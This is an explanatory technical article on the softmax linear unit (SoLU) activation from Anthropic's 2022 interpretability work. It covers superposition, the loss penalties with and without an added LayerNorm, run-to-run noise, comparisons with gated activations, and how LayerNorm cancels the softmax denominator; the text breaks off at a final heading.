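# Softmax linear units in transformers: their cost in loss and their replication record

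## What a softmax linear unit changes in a transformer

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The AI company Anthropic published it in June 2022 in *Softmax Linear Units*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) designed it to make individual neurons understandable to a person while keeping the model about as accurate as before. Researchers usually change an activation function to make a model more accurate or quicker to train.

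Elhage and colleagues work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into something like a readable computer program. The group had already done this for one- and two-layer transformers, but only those without MLP layers. Ordinary language models have MLP layers, and the group considered the failure to understand them a major obstacle to further progress.

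### MLP layers, neurons and activation functions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every position, and each block of the transformer updates that vector in two steps. An attention layer brings in information from other positions. Then an MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the MLP layer's output as

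W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is the activation function. W₁ turns h into a longer hidden vector and W₂ brings it back to the original length. In the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), h had 512 entries and the hidden vector 2,048.

Each entry of the hidden vector is a neuron. Its value at a given token is its activation, and it "fires" on a token when that value is large. The SoLU model that *Neuron to Graph* (2023) analysed has six MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 18,432 in total.

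Without an activation function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The function also distinguishes neurons from the coordinates of other vectors. If a vector has only matrix multiplications on either side, one can rotate its coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the model's output, so no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. An activation function that treats each coordinate separately removes this freedom. It therefore makes sense to ask what the fortieth neuron of an MLP layer responds to, but not what the fortieth entry of h responds to.

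### Why researchers want one feature per neuron

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters). Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a September follow-up to the SoLU paper. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too loose, because it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand is too strict, because a network may use properties that nobody understands yet. They settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The definition treats a neuron with a single meaning, which is what SoLU aims for, as the standard case and everything else as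 a departure from it.

Elhage and colleagues argue for such neurons by comparing a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for. If every neuron stood for one feature, a list of the neurons would also list the features, and researchers could study N separate items instead of a space whose volume grows exponentially with N. *Toy Models of Superposition* ties this to safety, because a researcher with a complete list of features could start to argue that a model lacks a certain harmful mechanism, rather than only report that they have not found it.

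Neurons often respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in an image model responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. Elhage and colleagues found polysemanticity especially severe in language models. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and that these captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. GPT-4 may have missed simple meanings for some of the others, so the figure probably overstates the problem.

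### Superposition as an explanation

The Circuits thread, the series of articles that includes *Zoom In* (2020), proposed superposition as a hypothesis to explain the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

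For example, two neurons can represent three features. If the neurons are the axes of a plane, the features can be three directions 120 degrees apart, and each feature is read by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B are read at half their true strength. The arrangement works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, because two of them then seldom occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since at least two features affect each neuron's activation.

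*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in very small trained networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were common. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, even though they interfered with one another.

If language models do the same, superposition is useful to them, and removing it should raise the loss, the measure of prediction error. Suppose that a layer of n neurons performs about as well as a layer of kn neurons with one feature each. If the smaller layer were restricted to one feature per neuron, it could represent only n features, and the model would get worse at predicting the tokens that the lost features had helped to predict. This happened in the toy networks, where a penalty on hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. The argument assumes a fixed number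 of neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought that a design with many more neurons, most of them inactive at any moment, might avoid the increase in loss.

The prediction also assumes that superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity, which remains an open question. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared in networks with enough neurons for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, notes that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some neurons that seem polysemantic may represent only one feature. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons that fire for both senses of "bank" encode the written word, which is a single feature.

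Removing polysemanticity of these kinds might not raise a model's loss. The loss of a SoLU model is therefore evidence about why neurons are polysemantic, as well as a measure of how much the change hurts performance. The evidence is fairly weak, because a new activation function can also raise the loss for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity, such as making the model harder to train.

### From GELU to SoLU

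The baseline models in the 2022 experiments used the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined it as

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GELU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Each neuron's output depends on that neuron's input alone.

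SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, the function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · softmax(x)ᵢ

The sigmoid is a special case of the softmax. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of sigmoid(z) by eᶻ gives eᶻ/(eᶻ + e⁰), the weight that a softmax gives to z in the list (z, 0). The sigmoid therefore compares a neuron's input with a fixed zero, while the softmax linear unit compares it with the inputs of all the other neurons in the layer and omits the factor of 1.7.

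Elhage and colleagues illustrate the result with three vectors, for an imaginary layer of four neurons. They print rounded outputs for two of them. To two decimal places the values are these, with GELU alongside:

| Input | GELU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

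With inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1), the strong neurons suppress the weak ones. The strong values are 4 times the weak ones before SoLU and about 80 times afterwards. The strong neurons also reduce each other's values by about half, because each receives just under half of the total weight. Barez and colleagues liken this competition to lateral inhibition, in which an active nerve cell damps its neighbours.

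The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) represents a feature with its own neuron. Because the other three entries are zero, the softmax linear unit keeps 95 per cent of that neuron's value.

In (1, 1, 1, 1) the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, and SoLU keeps only a quarter of each value. Part of the contrast with (4, 0, 0, 0) comes from the smaller input, so a fairer comparison is (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length. SoLU reduces it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, compared with 3.79 for the feature with its own neuron. A feature therefore produces a much larger output if it lines up with one neuron, which discourages superposition during training.

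The weak neurons in (4, 1, 4, 1) end at about 0.02, which the rounded version shows as 0, so a later operation can still enlarge their values. The competition also gets stronger as more neurons take part. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a single input of 4 among zeros would come out as 0.07, and an input would have to reach about 11 to keep 95 per cent of its value. In the larger 2022 models, which ran across several processors, the softmax covered only a subset of the neurons at a time. Elhage and colleagues saw no substantial effect of this splitting in informal tests.

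### LayerNorm, loss and the questions for the evidence

Most of the 2022 experiments added one more operation, a LayerNorm straight after SoLU. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, devised LayerNorm to speed up training. For a vector x with mean μ and standard deviation s, taken over its own entries, it computes

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ)/s + bᵢ

where the model learns the scale gᵢ and the shift bᵢ for each entry. Take (4, 1, 4, 1), with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5. Before the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1). It does exactly the same to (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any overall change of size. The researchers read their neurons after SoLU and before this extra LayerNorm.

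They measured how much the change hurt performance mainly by its effect on loss. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss there is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The 2022 models had losses between about 1.6 and 3 nats, which correspond to typical probabilities of about one in five and one in twenty for the right token.

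SoLU without the extra LayerNorm made models perform like ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding the LayerNorm removed this loss in performance, possibly by allowing superposition again. SoLU also raised the share of neurons that raters could interpret at a glance from about 35 to about 60 per cent, except in the largest model, where the gain was much smaller.

The evidence has to show how much SoLU raises a model's loss and whether anyone has reproduced its benefit. Reproducing the benefit requires a SoLU model and a GELU model that match in everything else, and raters who judge neurons from both without knowing which model each neuron came from. Simply working with a SoLU model does not count. *Neuron to Graph*, for instance, took it as established that such models have more neurons with a single meaning.

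## The measured loss gap against GELU models

Elhage and colleagues published learning curves for SoLU models with the extra LayerNorm, at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. They reported their results for bare SoLU, which lacks that LayerNorm, in little more than a sentence. Preliminary experiments showed a penalty of 30 to 50 per cent in model size, which was greater for larger models, but they gave no curves, losses in nats or list of the sizes they had tried. There is therefore much less evidence for the penalty than for the claim that SoLU with LayerNorm avoids it.

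### Effective model size and its value in nats

Both results are effective model sizes. A model's effective size is the size of the baseline model that would reach the same loss, divided by the tested model's own size. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, baseline models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters have losses of 2.3 and 2.1, so a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 would have an effective size of 2. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so this measure magnifies small differences in loss.

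The calculation needs a curve of baseline loss against model size. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Anthropic drew a month before the SoLU paper. The researchers trained models of many sizes on ordinary text, fitted a power law to the losses, and used the fit to work out the effective size of models trained partly on repeated text.

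To turn an effective size back into nats, one needs the slope of the curve. Elhage and colleagues do not state theirs, but a well-known earlier estimate can stand in for it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed

L(N) = (N꜀/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and token positions, and N꜀ is a constant. Suppose that a model with N parameters performs like a baseline with rN. The constant cancels, and the model's loss exceeds that of a baseline of its own size by the factor

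L(rN)/L(N) = r^(−0.076)

For a model that performs like a baseline half its size, r is 0.5 and the factor is 1.054. If the baseline's loss is 2 nats, the model's loss is about 2.11.

This conversion is only an illustration, because Kaplan and colleagues used different text, a different vocabulary and shorter contexts, all of which can change the curve. Hernandez and colleagues give rough losses of 2.2 nats at 400 million parameters and 2.0 at 800 million for Anthropic's own models, a slope nearly twice as steep as Kaplan's. The table shows both slopes applied to a baseline loss of 2 nats.

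| Result | Effective size | Change in loss, exponent of Kaplan and colleagues | Change in loss, figures of Hernandez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare SoLU, upper end of penalty | 0.50 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| Bare SoLU, lower end of penalty | 0.70 | +0.055 | +0.10 |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, worst case | 0.95 | +0.008 | +0.014 |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 50 billion parameters | 1.01 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
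| SoLU with LayerNorm, best case | 1.05 | −0.007 | −0.013 |

Elhage and colleagues equate a 5 per cent change in model size with about 0.01 nats of loss in most cases, which falls between the values in the two columns. Whichever slope one uses, the penalty for SoLU without LayerNorm is roughly 7 to 14 times the largest penalty with it.

A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the right token a probability about 1 per cent lower on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.11 nats makes it about 10 per cent lower. A bare SoLU model would need between 1.4 and 2 times as many parameters to match the baseline, and training it on the same amount of text would take proportionally more computation. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and Elhage and colleagues thought few companies would spend millions more to get an equally good model, even if the gain in interpretability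 were dramatic.

### The matched series of models

For the main comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, each size with about four times the parameters of the one before. They took the baseline architecture from Anthropic's earlier work. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a series with matching sizes, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 64 layers and 52 billion. Those models trained on 400 billion tokens, about a tenth of them Python code. Each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and 32,768 in the largest.

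Each SoLU model had all the same hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, as its baseline, and the same architecture apart from the activation function and its LayerNorm. In the larger models, the researchers split both the softmax and the LayerNorm across processors, so the largest SoLU models computed a slightly different function from the smallest.

At every model size, SoLU with LayerNorm had an effective size between 0.95 and 1.05. A typical difference of 0.01 nats is well under 1 per cent of the total loss. Elhage and colleagues noticed a possible trend in SoLU's favour among the larger models, where the effective size reached 1.01 at 50 billion parameters, but they thought all the differences were probably noise.

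The main strength of this experiment is its range of model sizes. The largest model on the curves has thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest, so a loss penalty that grew steadily with size would probably have shown up. According to the preliminary finding, the penalty for SoLU without LayerNorm grew with size. Testing the LayerNorm version only on small models would therefore have left open the most important question, whether its penalty grows too.

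### Downstream tasks and training speed

A model can match another's average loss and still be worse at a particular task. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data of which 3 per cent was repeated text. At the most harmful number of repetitions, the models' effective size fell by at most 15 per cent on ordinary text, but by up to a factor of three on a test of copying a paragraph.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also compared their models on seven sets of tasks:

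- LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage
- ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist of science questions
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description
- MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects
- TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge
- arithmetic problems

Overall performance was similar at every size. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the baseline at TriviaQA, but neither had a systematic advantage on the other tasks.

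The lower TriviaQA score may mean that SoLU models store less in their MLP layers, to which other researchers had traced the recall of facts. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later conjectured, from a different kind of experiment, that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. But the gain in arithmetic would also need explaining, and benchmark scores can vary a lot between training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight random seeds and found large differences in accuracy, although HellaSwag was relatively stable. Substantial differences remained even when the data came in the same order and only the starting weights varied. Without repeated runs of the SoLU models, the two task differences are hard to interpret.

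SoLU slowed training by less than 1 per cent. The softmax adds very little computation compared with the large matrix multiplications on either side of it, provided that its GPU code is efficient. Even this slowdown is avoidable in principle, because with the LayerNorm in place one could train an equivalent model that uses a plain exponential and switch to SoLU afterwards.

### How much run-to-run noise could hide

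Elhage and colleagues don't mention repeating runs with different seeds, so each point on their curves appears to come from one SoLU run and one baseline run. Even two runs of the same architecture end with slightly different losses. Whether "no cost" is a fair description depends on how large those differences usually are.

Published estimates of the variation between runs disagree. Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.05 nats for a 3-million-parameter model and advised averaging several runs before trusting any smaller difference. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led that work, also co-wrote the SoLU paper. By that rule, every difference in the LayerNorm comparison is too small to interpret.

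More recent measurements are lower. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.008 nats across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, although the model trained on only 200 million tokens. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained 111-million-parameter models from five seeds each and described the variation as remarkably low, except at very high learning rates. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the baseline's standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.008 nats at 9 million parameters and 0.0002 at 30 million.

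The SoLU results themselves also suggest that 0.05 is too high for these models. If single runs had varied by that much, the differences between paired models would have scattered by about 0.07 nats. They would hardly have all landed within about 0.01 of zero. (If both models in a pair saw the same text in the same order, some of the noise would have cancelled out.)

If the standard deviation of the loss for one run is 0.008 nats, which is plausible, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.011. Two runs of the same architecture would then be expected to differ by roughly 0.01. A real penalty of 0.02 nats could easily go unnoticed in a single pair. At a loss of 2, that penalty is equivalent to making the model about 12 per cent smaller, using the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues. Several pairs are more informative. If the curves contain seven sizes,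 as the earlier series did, an average penalty much above 0.01 nats, equivalent to about 6 per cent of model size, would be surprising.

So the data suggest that any penalty from using SoLU is equivalent to losing at most about 6 per cent of the parameters, which is still a good result, but they do not support the apparent improvement at large sizes. Later work on activation functions shows that a small advantage can reverse as models grow. At 9 million parameters, MemGLU, a proposed replacement for the now-common activation function SwiGLU, beat it by 0.11 per cent and did better in all three pairs of runs. At 30 million parameters, MemGLU lost by 0.12 per cent and did worse in all three pairs.

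Bare SoLU's loss penalty of 0.055 to 0.11 nats is about five to ten times the expected scatter between two runs. That is too large for such noise to explain, but the cause of the penalty is uncertain.

### What the missing tuning could change

Elhage and colleagues did not search for the best hyperparameters for either the SoLU or the GELU models. They argue that this probably makes SoLU look worse than it is, because the baseline's settings came from earlier GELU models and resembled those of other groups, while nobody had tuned them for SoLU. This seems reasonable, since a new activation function is more likely to gain from tuning than one whose settings researchers have already had a chance to improve.

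It is unclear how much the SoLU and GELU models would each gain from a hyperparameter search. The baseline's settings were established but not necessarily optimal, and if a search had helped GELU more, SoLU would have slightly higher loss instead of matching it. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, also held hyperparameters fixed while they tested many changes to the transformer. Two variants did so badly with the standard optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, that the researchers switched them to another one. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement in their setup, and they suspected that gains often depend on details of the implementation. SoLU's parity with GELU could depend on such details too. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base architecture, with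 a few less common choices such as a mixture of dense and sparse attention, on one dataset.

Tuning matters more for bare SoLU, because the size of its loss penalty is part of the evidence for superposition. At the start of training, when no neuron stands out, a softmax over n neurons gives each a weight of about 1/n. SoLU then shrinks every value by a factor of about 2,000 in a layer of 2,048 neurons, and about 33,000 in a layer of 32,768 neurons if the softmax covers the whole layer. GELU doesn't shrink values this way, so with starting weights and learning rates chosen for GELU, the MLP layers of a bare SoLU model could begin with almost no influence on the output and learn slowly.

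This would produce a penalty, plausibly growing with model size, even if the network had no superposition to lose. Rescaling the values or changing the learning rate might remove part of it. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this, so it is safer to treat 30 to 50 per cent as the penalty for putting SoLU into a GELU model without adjustment. The penalty for giving up superposition could be lower.

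The main comparison also lacks a control. The SoLU models had an extra LayerNorm in every MLP layer and the baselines did not. If that LayerNorm would also have improved a GELU model, then SoLU itself still increases loss, and the LayerNorm offsets the increase. Testing a GELU model with the extra LayerNorm would settle this. Elhage and colleagues trained one such model, with 16 layers, to separate the effects of SoLU and the LayerNorm on neurons, but they report no loss for it. The missing control matters for judging what SoLU itself does to performance, but not for judging whether SoLU and the LayerNorm together are competitive.

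### Parity with GELU after the move to gated activations

GELU was a reasonable baseline in June 2022. Four months later, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) still described it as the usual choice for large language models. Since then many developers have moved to gated activations, in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers. The most common is SwiGLU, which changes the MLP layer to

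W₂ · (Swish(W₁h) ⊙ Vh)

where V is an additional matrix of weights, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) is a close relative of GELU. GEGLU is the same with GELU in place of Swish. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, list the Llama and OLMo models as users of SwiGLU and Gemma as a user of GEGLU.

Gated activations spread because they lower the loss. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared them with ungated functions in models that fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameters and computation equal. The final losses were 1.679 nats for GELU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. The losses for the ungated functions were all between 1.677 and 1.683, so adding a gate made far more difference than changing the activation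 function. He also trained each design four times for a shorter period, and the losses varied by only 0.003 to 0.010. Fedus and colleagues also found that SwiGLU and GEGLU improved performance without making the models slower.

The gap of about 0.045 nats between gated and ungated models is several times as large as any difference between SoLU with LayerNorm and GELU. Under the scaling exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, a gated model would match an ungated one with 1.4 times as many parameters. A model that only matches GELU would therefore perform like a gated model about 30 per cent smaller, which is the lower end of the penalty for bare SoLU. The conversion is rough because Shazeer's models had a different architecture and task from those used to derive the exponent.

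Other comparisons found smaller advantages for SwiGLU. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* reports average scores of 42.95 for SwiGLU and 42.79 for GELU on a set of language tasks, after training on 112 billion tokens. The team kept GELU for its final model because SwiGLU had at first run more slowly, then traced the slowdown to an awkward choice of layer width and recommended SwiGLU for future models. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, an ungated function, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size and reached 1 per cent of the training loss, which might make pretraining 20 to 25 per cent faster, although SwiGLU ran up to 5 per cent slower. Under the same exponent, 1 per cent of the loss is equivalent to about 14 per cent of model size, well outside the 5 per cent band in which SoLU and GELU were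 equal.

Researchers who propose a new activation function now tend to test it against SwiGLU. *ParGLU* (2026), for example, did so at three model sizes with three seeds each. Its function beat SwiGLU with every seed at 75 and 152 million parameters, but with only one seed at 30 million.

There appears to be no published comparison between a SoLU model and a gated one. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) discusses SoLU as a forerunner of its own interpretable architecture, which allows only a fixed number of neurons to be active at once. Its baselines are ordinary ReLU models without gates, and all 35 of its models share one random seed.

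If SoLU replaced Swish in the formula above and the second factor stayed the same, the gate might bring the same improvement as it does for GELU. The effect on neurons is harder to guess. Gerstner and Schütze point out that each of a gated neuron's two factors can be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. In one neuron of an OLMo model, only the case with both factors negative had a meaning that was easy to relate to the neuron's weights. A softmax over one of the factors would not prevent this, so a gated SoLU model could recover the lower loss and still have neurons with several meanings.

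## Why an extra LayerNorm removes the penalty

Without an extra LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like GELU models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding one to each MLP layer made them perform as well as GELU models of the same size. Elhage and colleagues added it because they thought SoLU's outputs might be badly scaled and hard to train with. They later came to believe that the LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU was meant to do.

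### The softmax denominator cancels

Write yᵢ for xᵢ · exp(xᵢ), and Z for the denominator of the softmax, which is the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the neurons. Then

SoLU(x)ᵢ = yᵢ / Z

Z changes from token to token, but at any one token it is the same positive number for every neuron. If the vector y has mean μ and standard deviation s, then y/Z has mean μ/Z and standard deviation s/Z. Putting these into the formula for LayerNorm gives

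LN(SoLU(x))ᵢ = gᵢ · (yᵢ/Z − μ/Z) / (s/Z) + bᵢ

= gᵢ · (yᵢ − μ)/s + bᵢ

= LN(y)ᵢ

So LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)). This also holds for the larger models, in which each processor applied SoLU and LayerNorm to its own share of the neurons, because each share has its own Z, which cancels within that share.

A SoLU model with LayerNorm therefore makes the same predictions as a model whose activation function is x · exp(x), also followed by LayerNorm. In that function, as in GELU, each neuron's value depends only on its own input. The competition between neurons through the softmax, SoLU's most distinctive property, has no effect on the model's output.

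The function x · exp(x) still grows steeply. It is 2.7 at an input of 1, 218 at 4 and 23,848 at 8, so strong neurons still have much larger outputs than weak ones. LayerNorm also adds some competition between neurons, because one very large value increases s and so shrinks all the others.

Z still affects what researchers see because they read the neurons before the LayerNorm. For example, a neuron in a layer of 3,072 might have an input of 4 at two different tokens. All the other neurons have inputs of 0 at the first token, but one of them has an input of 8 at the second. The exponential activation, x·exp(x), gives 218 both times, while SoLU gives 0.070 at the first token and 0.036 at the second. The snippets on which a neuron fires most strongly therefore depend partly on Z. If two models had the same weights and predictions, but one used SoLU and the other used the exponential, raters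 could see different snippets for the same neuron.

### A feature spread over 1,536 neurons

The cancellation matters most for features that many neurons share. If a layer has 3,072 neurons, with half of the inputs at 1 and the other half at 0, Z is 1,536 × 2.718 + 1,536, or about 5,711. SoLU then turns each 1 into 2.718/5,711, or about 0.0005, so a researcher looking at these neurons would see almost no activation. But the values have a mean of 0.00024 and a standard deviation of 0.00024, so LayerNorm turns them into +1 and −1, before the learned scale and shift.

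If only one neuron is active and all the others are at 0, LayerNorm turns the active neuron's value into √3,071, or about 55.4, and the others into about −0.02, whatever positive value the SoLU gives the active neuron. Both output vectors have the same length, √3,072 or about 55.4, because LayerNorm gives every vector of n entries a length of √n unless all its entries are equal.

The table shows the two cases from start to finish. The single neuron's input is 39.2, so that both input vectors also have the same length.

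| | 1,536 neurons at 1, the rest at 0 | One neuron at 39.2, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Largest value after SoLU | 0.0005 | 39.2 |
| Length after SoLU | 0.019 | 39.2 |
| Largest value after ideal LayerNorm | 1 | 55.4 |
| Length after ideal LayerNorm | 55.4 | 55.4 |

SoLU makes the spread-out vector about 2,100 times shorter than the concentrated one, and LayerNorm removes the whole difference in length before W₂, the second matrix of the MLP layer, receives the values. There are far more than 3,072 ways to choose which half of the neurons is at 1, and two halves chosen at random give vectors that are almost at right angles after LayerNorm, as superposition requires.

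Elhage and colleagues suggest that this produces two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever one of them is present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when none of those is present. The same happens in the example, where the spread-out pattern alone leaves the two halves of the layer 2 apart after LayerNorm. If one of the neurons at 0 rises to 4, that gap shrinks to 0.66, and if it rises to 8, to 0.006.

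The two models are not exactly equivalent under the default settings of PyTorch's *LayerNorm*, a standard implementation, because its denominator is √(s² + ε) instead of s. The constant ε, 0.00001 by default, prevents division by zero. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their derivation, but it matters for values this small. In the spread-out case s² is only about 0.00000006, so ε makes up nearly all of the denominator, and the outputs are ±0.075 instead of ±1. With the exponential function, the outputs would still be ±1, because the values being normalized are thousands of times larger.

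This limits how much LayerNorm can restore, mainly for the most widely spread features. A pattern of 30 neurons at 4, with the rest at 0, still reaches 82 per cent of its ideal size. A model could also learn larger inputs. With half of the neurons at 10 instead of 1, the outputs would be ±0.72.

### Better optimisation or smuggled features

There are two explanations for why the LayerNorm helps, and both may be partly right.

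The first explanation is better optimisation: SoLU's tiny outputs at the start of training may have made models without the extra LayerNorm slow to learn. If the 3,072 inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.001. LayerNorm multiplies them by about 300, even with ε in the denominator, so the MLP layer affects the model's predictions from the beginning. If this explanation is right, the penalty is weak evidence of how many features the model needed to represent.

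The other explanation is the smuggling hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues propose that features spread thinly over many neurons pass through SoLU as small values, which the LayerNorm then enlarges. On this account, SoLU alone performed badly because it suppressed features the model needed, and the LayerNorm helped by making them usable again. Elhage and colleagues claim only that smuggling explains at least part of the improvement.

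An experiment could separate the two explanations by multiplying SoLU's output by a fixed number, such as 3,000, instead of adding a LayerNorm. The values would start at a sensible size, but the multiplier would enlarge every token's vector equally, so a spread-out feature would stay as weak relative to a concentrated one as it is in bare SoLU. The multiplier also would not let the model compute anything new, since larger weights in W₂ could have the same effect. If most of the penalty disappeared, better optimisation would be the likely cause. If it stayed, the model would seem to need a rescaling that differs from token to token, as smuggling requires. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

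Researchers can also test the smuggling hypothesis on a trained model. If the small values carry features that the model needs, setting them to zero before the LayerNorm should raise the loss noticeably. Neurons should also respond to more unrelated things after the LayerNorm than before it, especially when they fire weakly. The optimisation account does not require either result, though it does not rule them out.

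### What a LayerNorm does for GELU

GELU does not suppress features spread across neurons, so a LayerNorm placed after it has no suppressed features to restore. If adding the LayerNorm still lowers the loss, LayerNorm must have some other benefit.

Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, found a benefit from extra LayerNorms eight months before the SoLU paper. They added one immediately after GELU in each MLP layer and another after attention, along with a learned scale for each attention head. They did this because early layers in the usual transformer design receive much larger gradients than later ones, and the additions bring the gradients closer in size. The LayerNorms after GELU learned smaller scales in the early layers, which reduced the gradients there. Models with all the additions could also train at higher learning rates. At 2.7 billion parameters, the standard model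 failed to train at a learning rate that worked for the modified one.

Shleifer and colleagues then removed the additions one at a time from a model with 125 million parameters, which also had a learned scale on the connection that bypasses each MLP layer. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The full design reached 15.88, compared with 16.14 without the LayerNorm after GELU and 16.37 for the baseline with none of the additions. Removing that LayerNorm therefore raised the loss by 0.016 nats. A version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from the rescaling.

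The NormFormer result is the closest published result to the control missing from the SoLU paper, which reports only neuron ratings for its GELU model with the extra LayerNorm. NormFormer gives a loss for GELU followed by a LayerNorm, but always in combination with other changes. It shows the effect of removing the LayerNorm from a modified design, which may differ from the effect of adding it to a plain GELU model. *Foundation Transformers* (2022) describes another design, MAGNETO, with a LayerNorm between the activation function and the output matrix, but it also has an extra LayerNorm in the attention layers. There seems to be no published loss for a GELU model in which the LayerNorm after the activation function is the only change.

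If the 0.016 nats carried over to Anthropic's models, SoLU would compare slightly worse with GELU. At a baseline loss of 2, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent makes 0.016 nats equivalent to about 10 per cent of model size, which is more than the largest difference between SoLU with LayerNorm and plain GELU.

The same 0.016 nats is well below the estimated penalty for bare SoLU, which is 0.055 to 0.11 nats at the same baseline loss and exponent. Optimisation could still be the main explanation, because SoLU's outputs start much smaller than GELU's and so give a LayerNorm more to correct. Even a perfect GELU control would show only how much SoLU raises the loss, not why the LayerNorm helps it so much.

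### The "left" and "right" neuron

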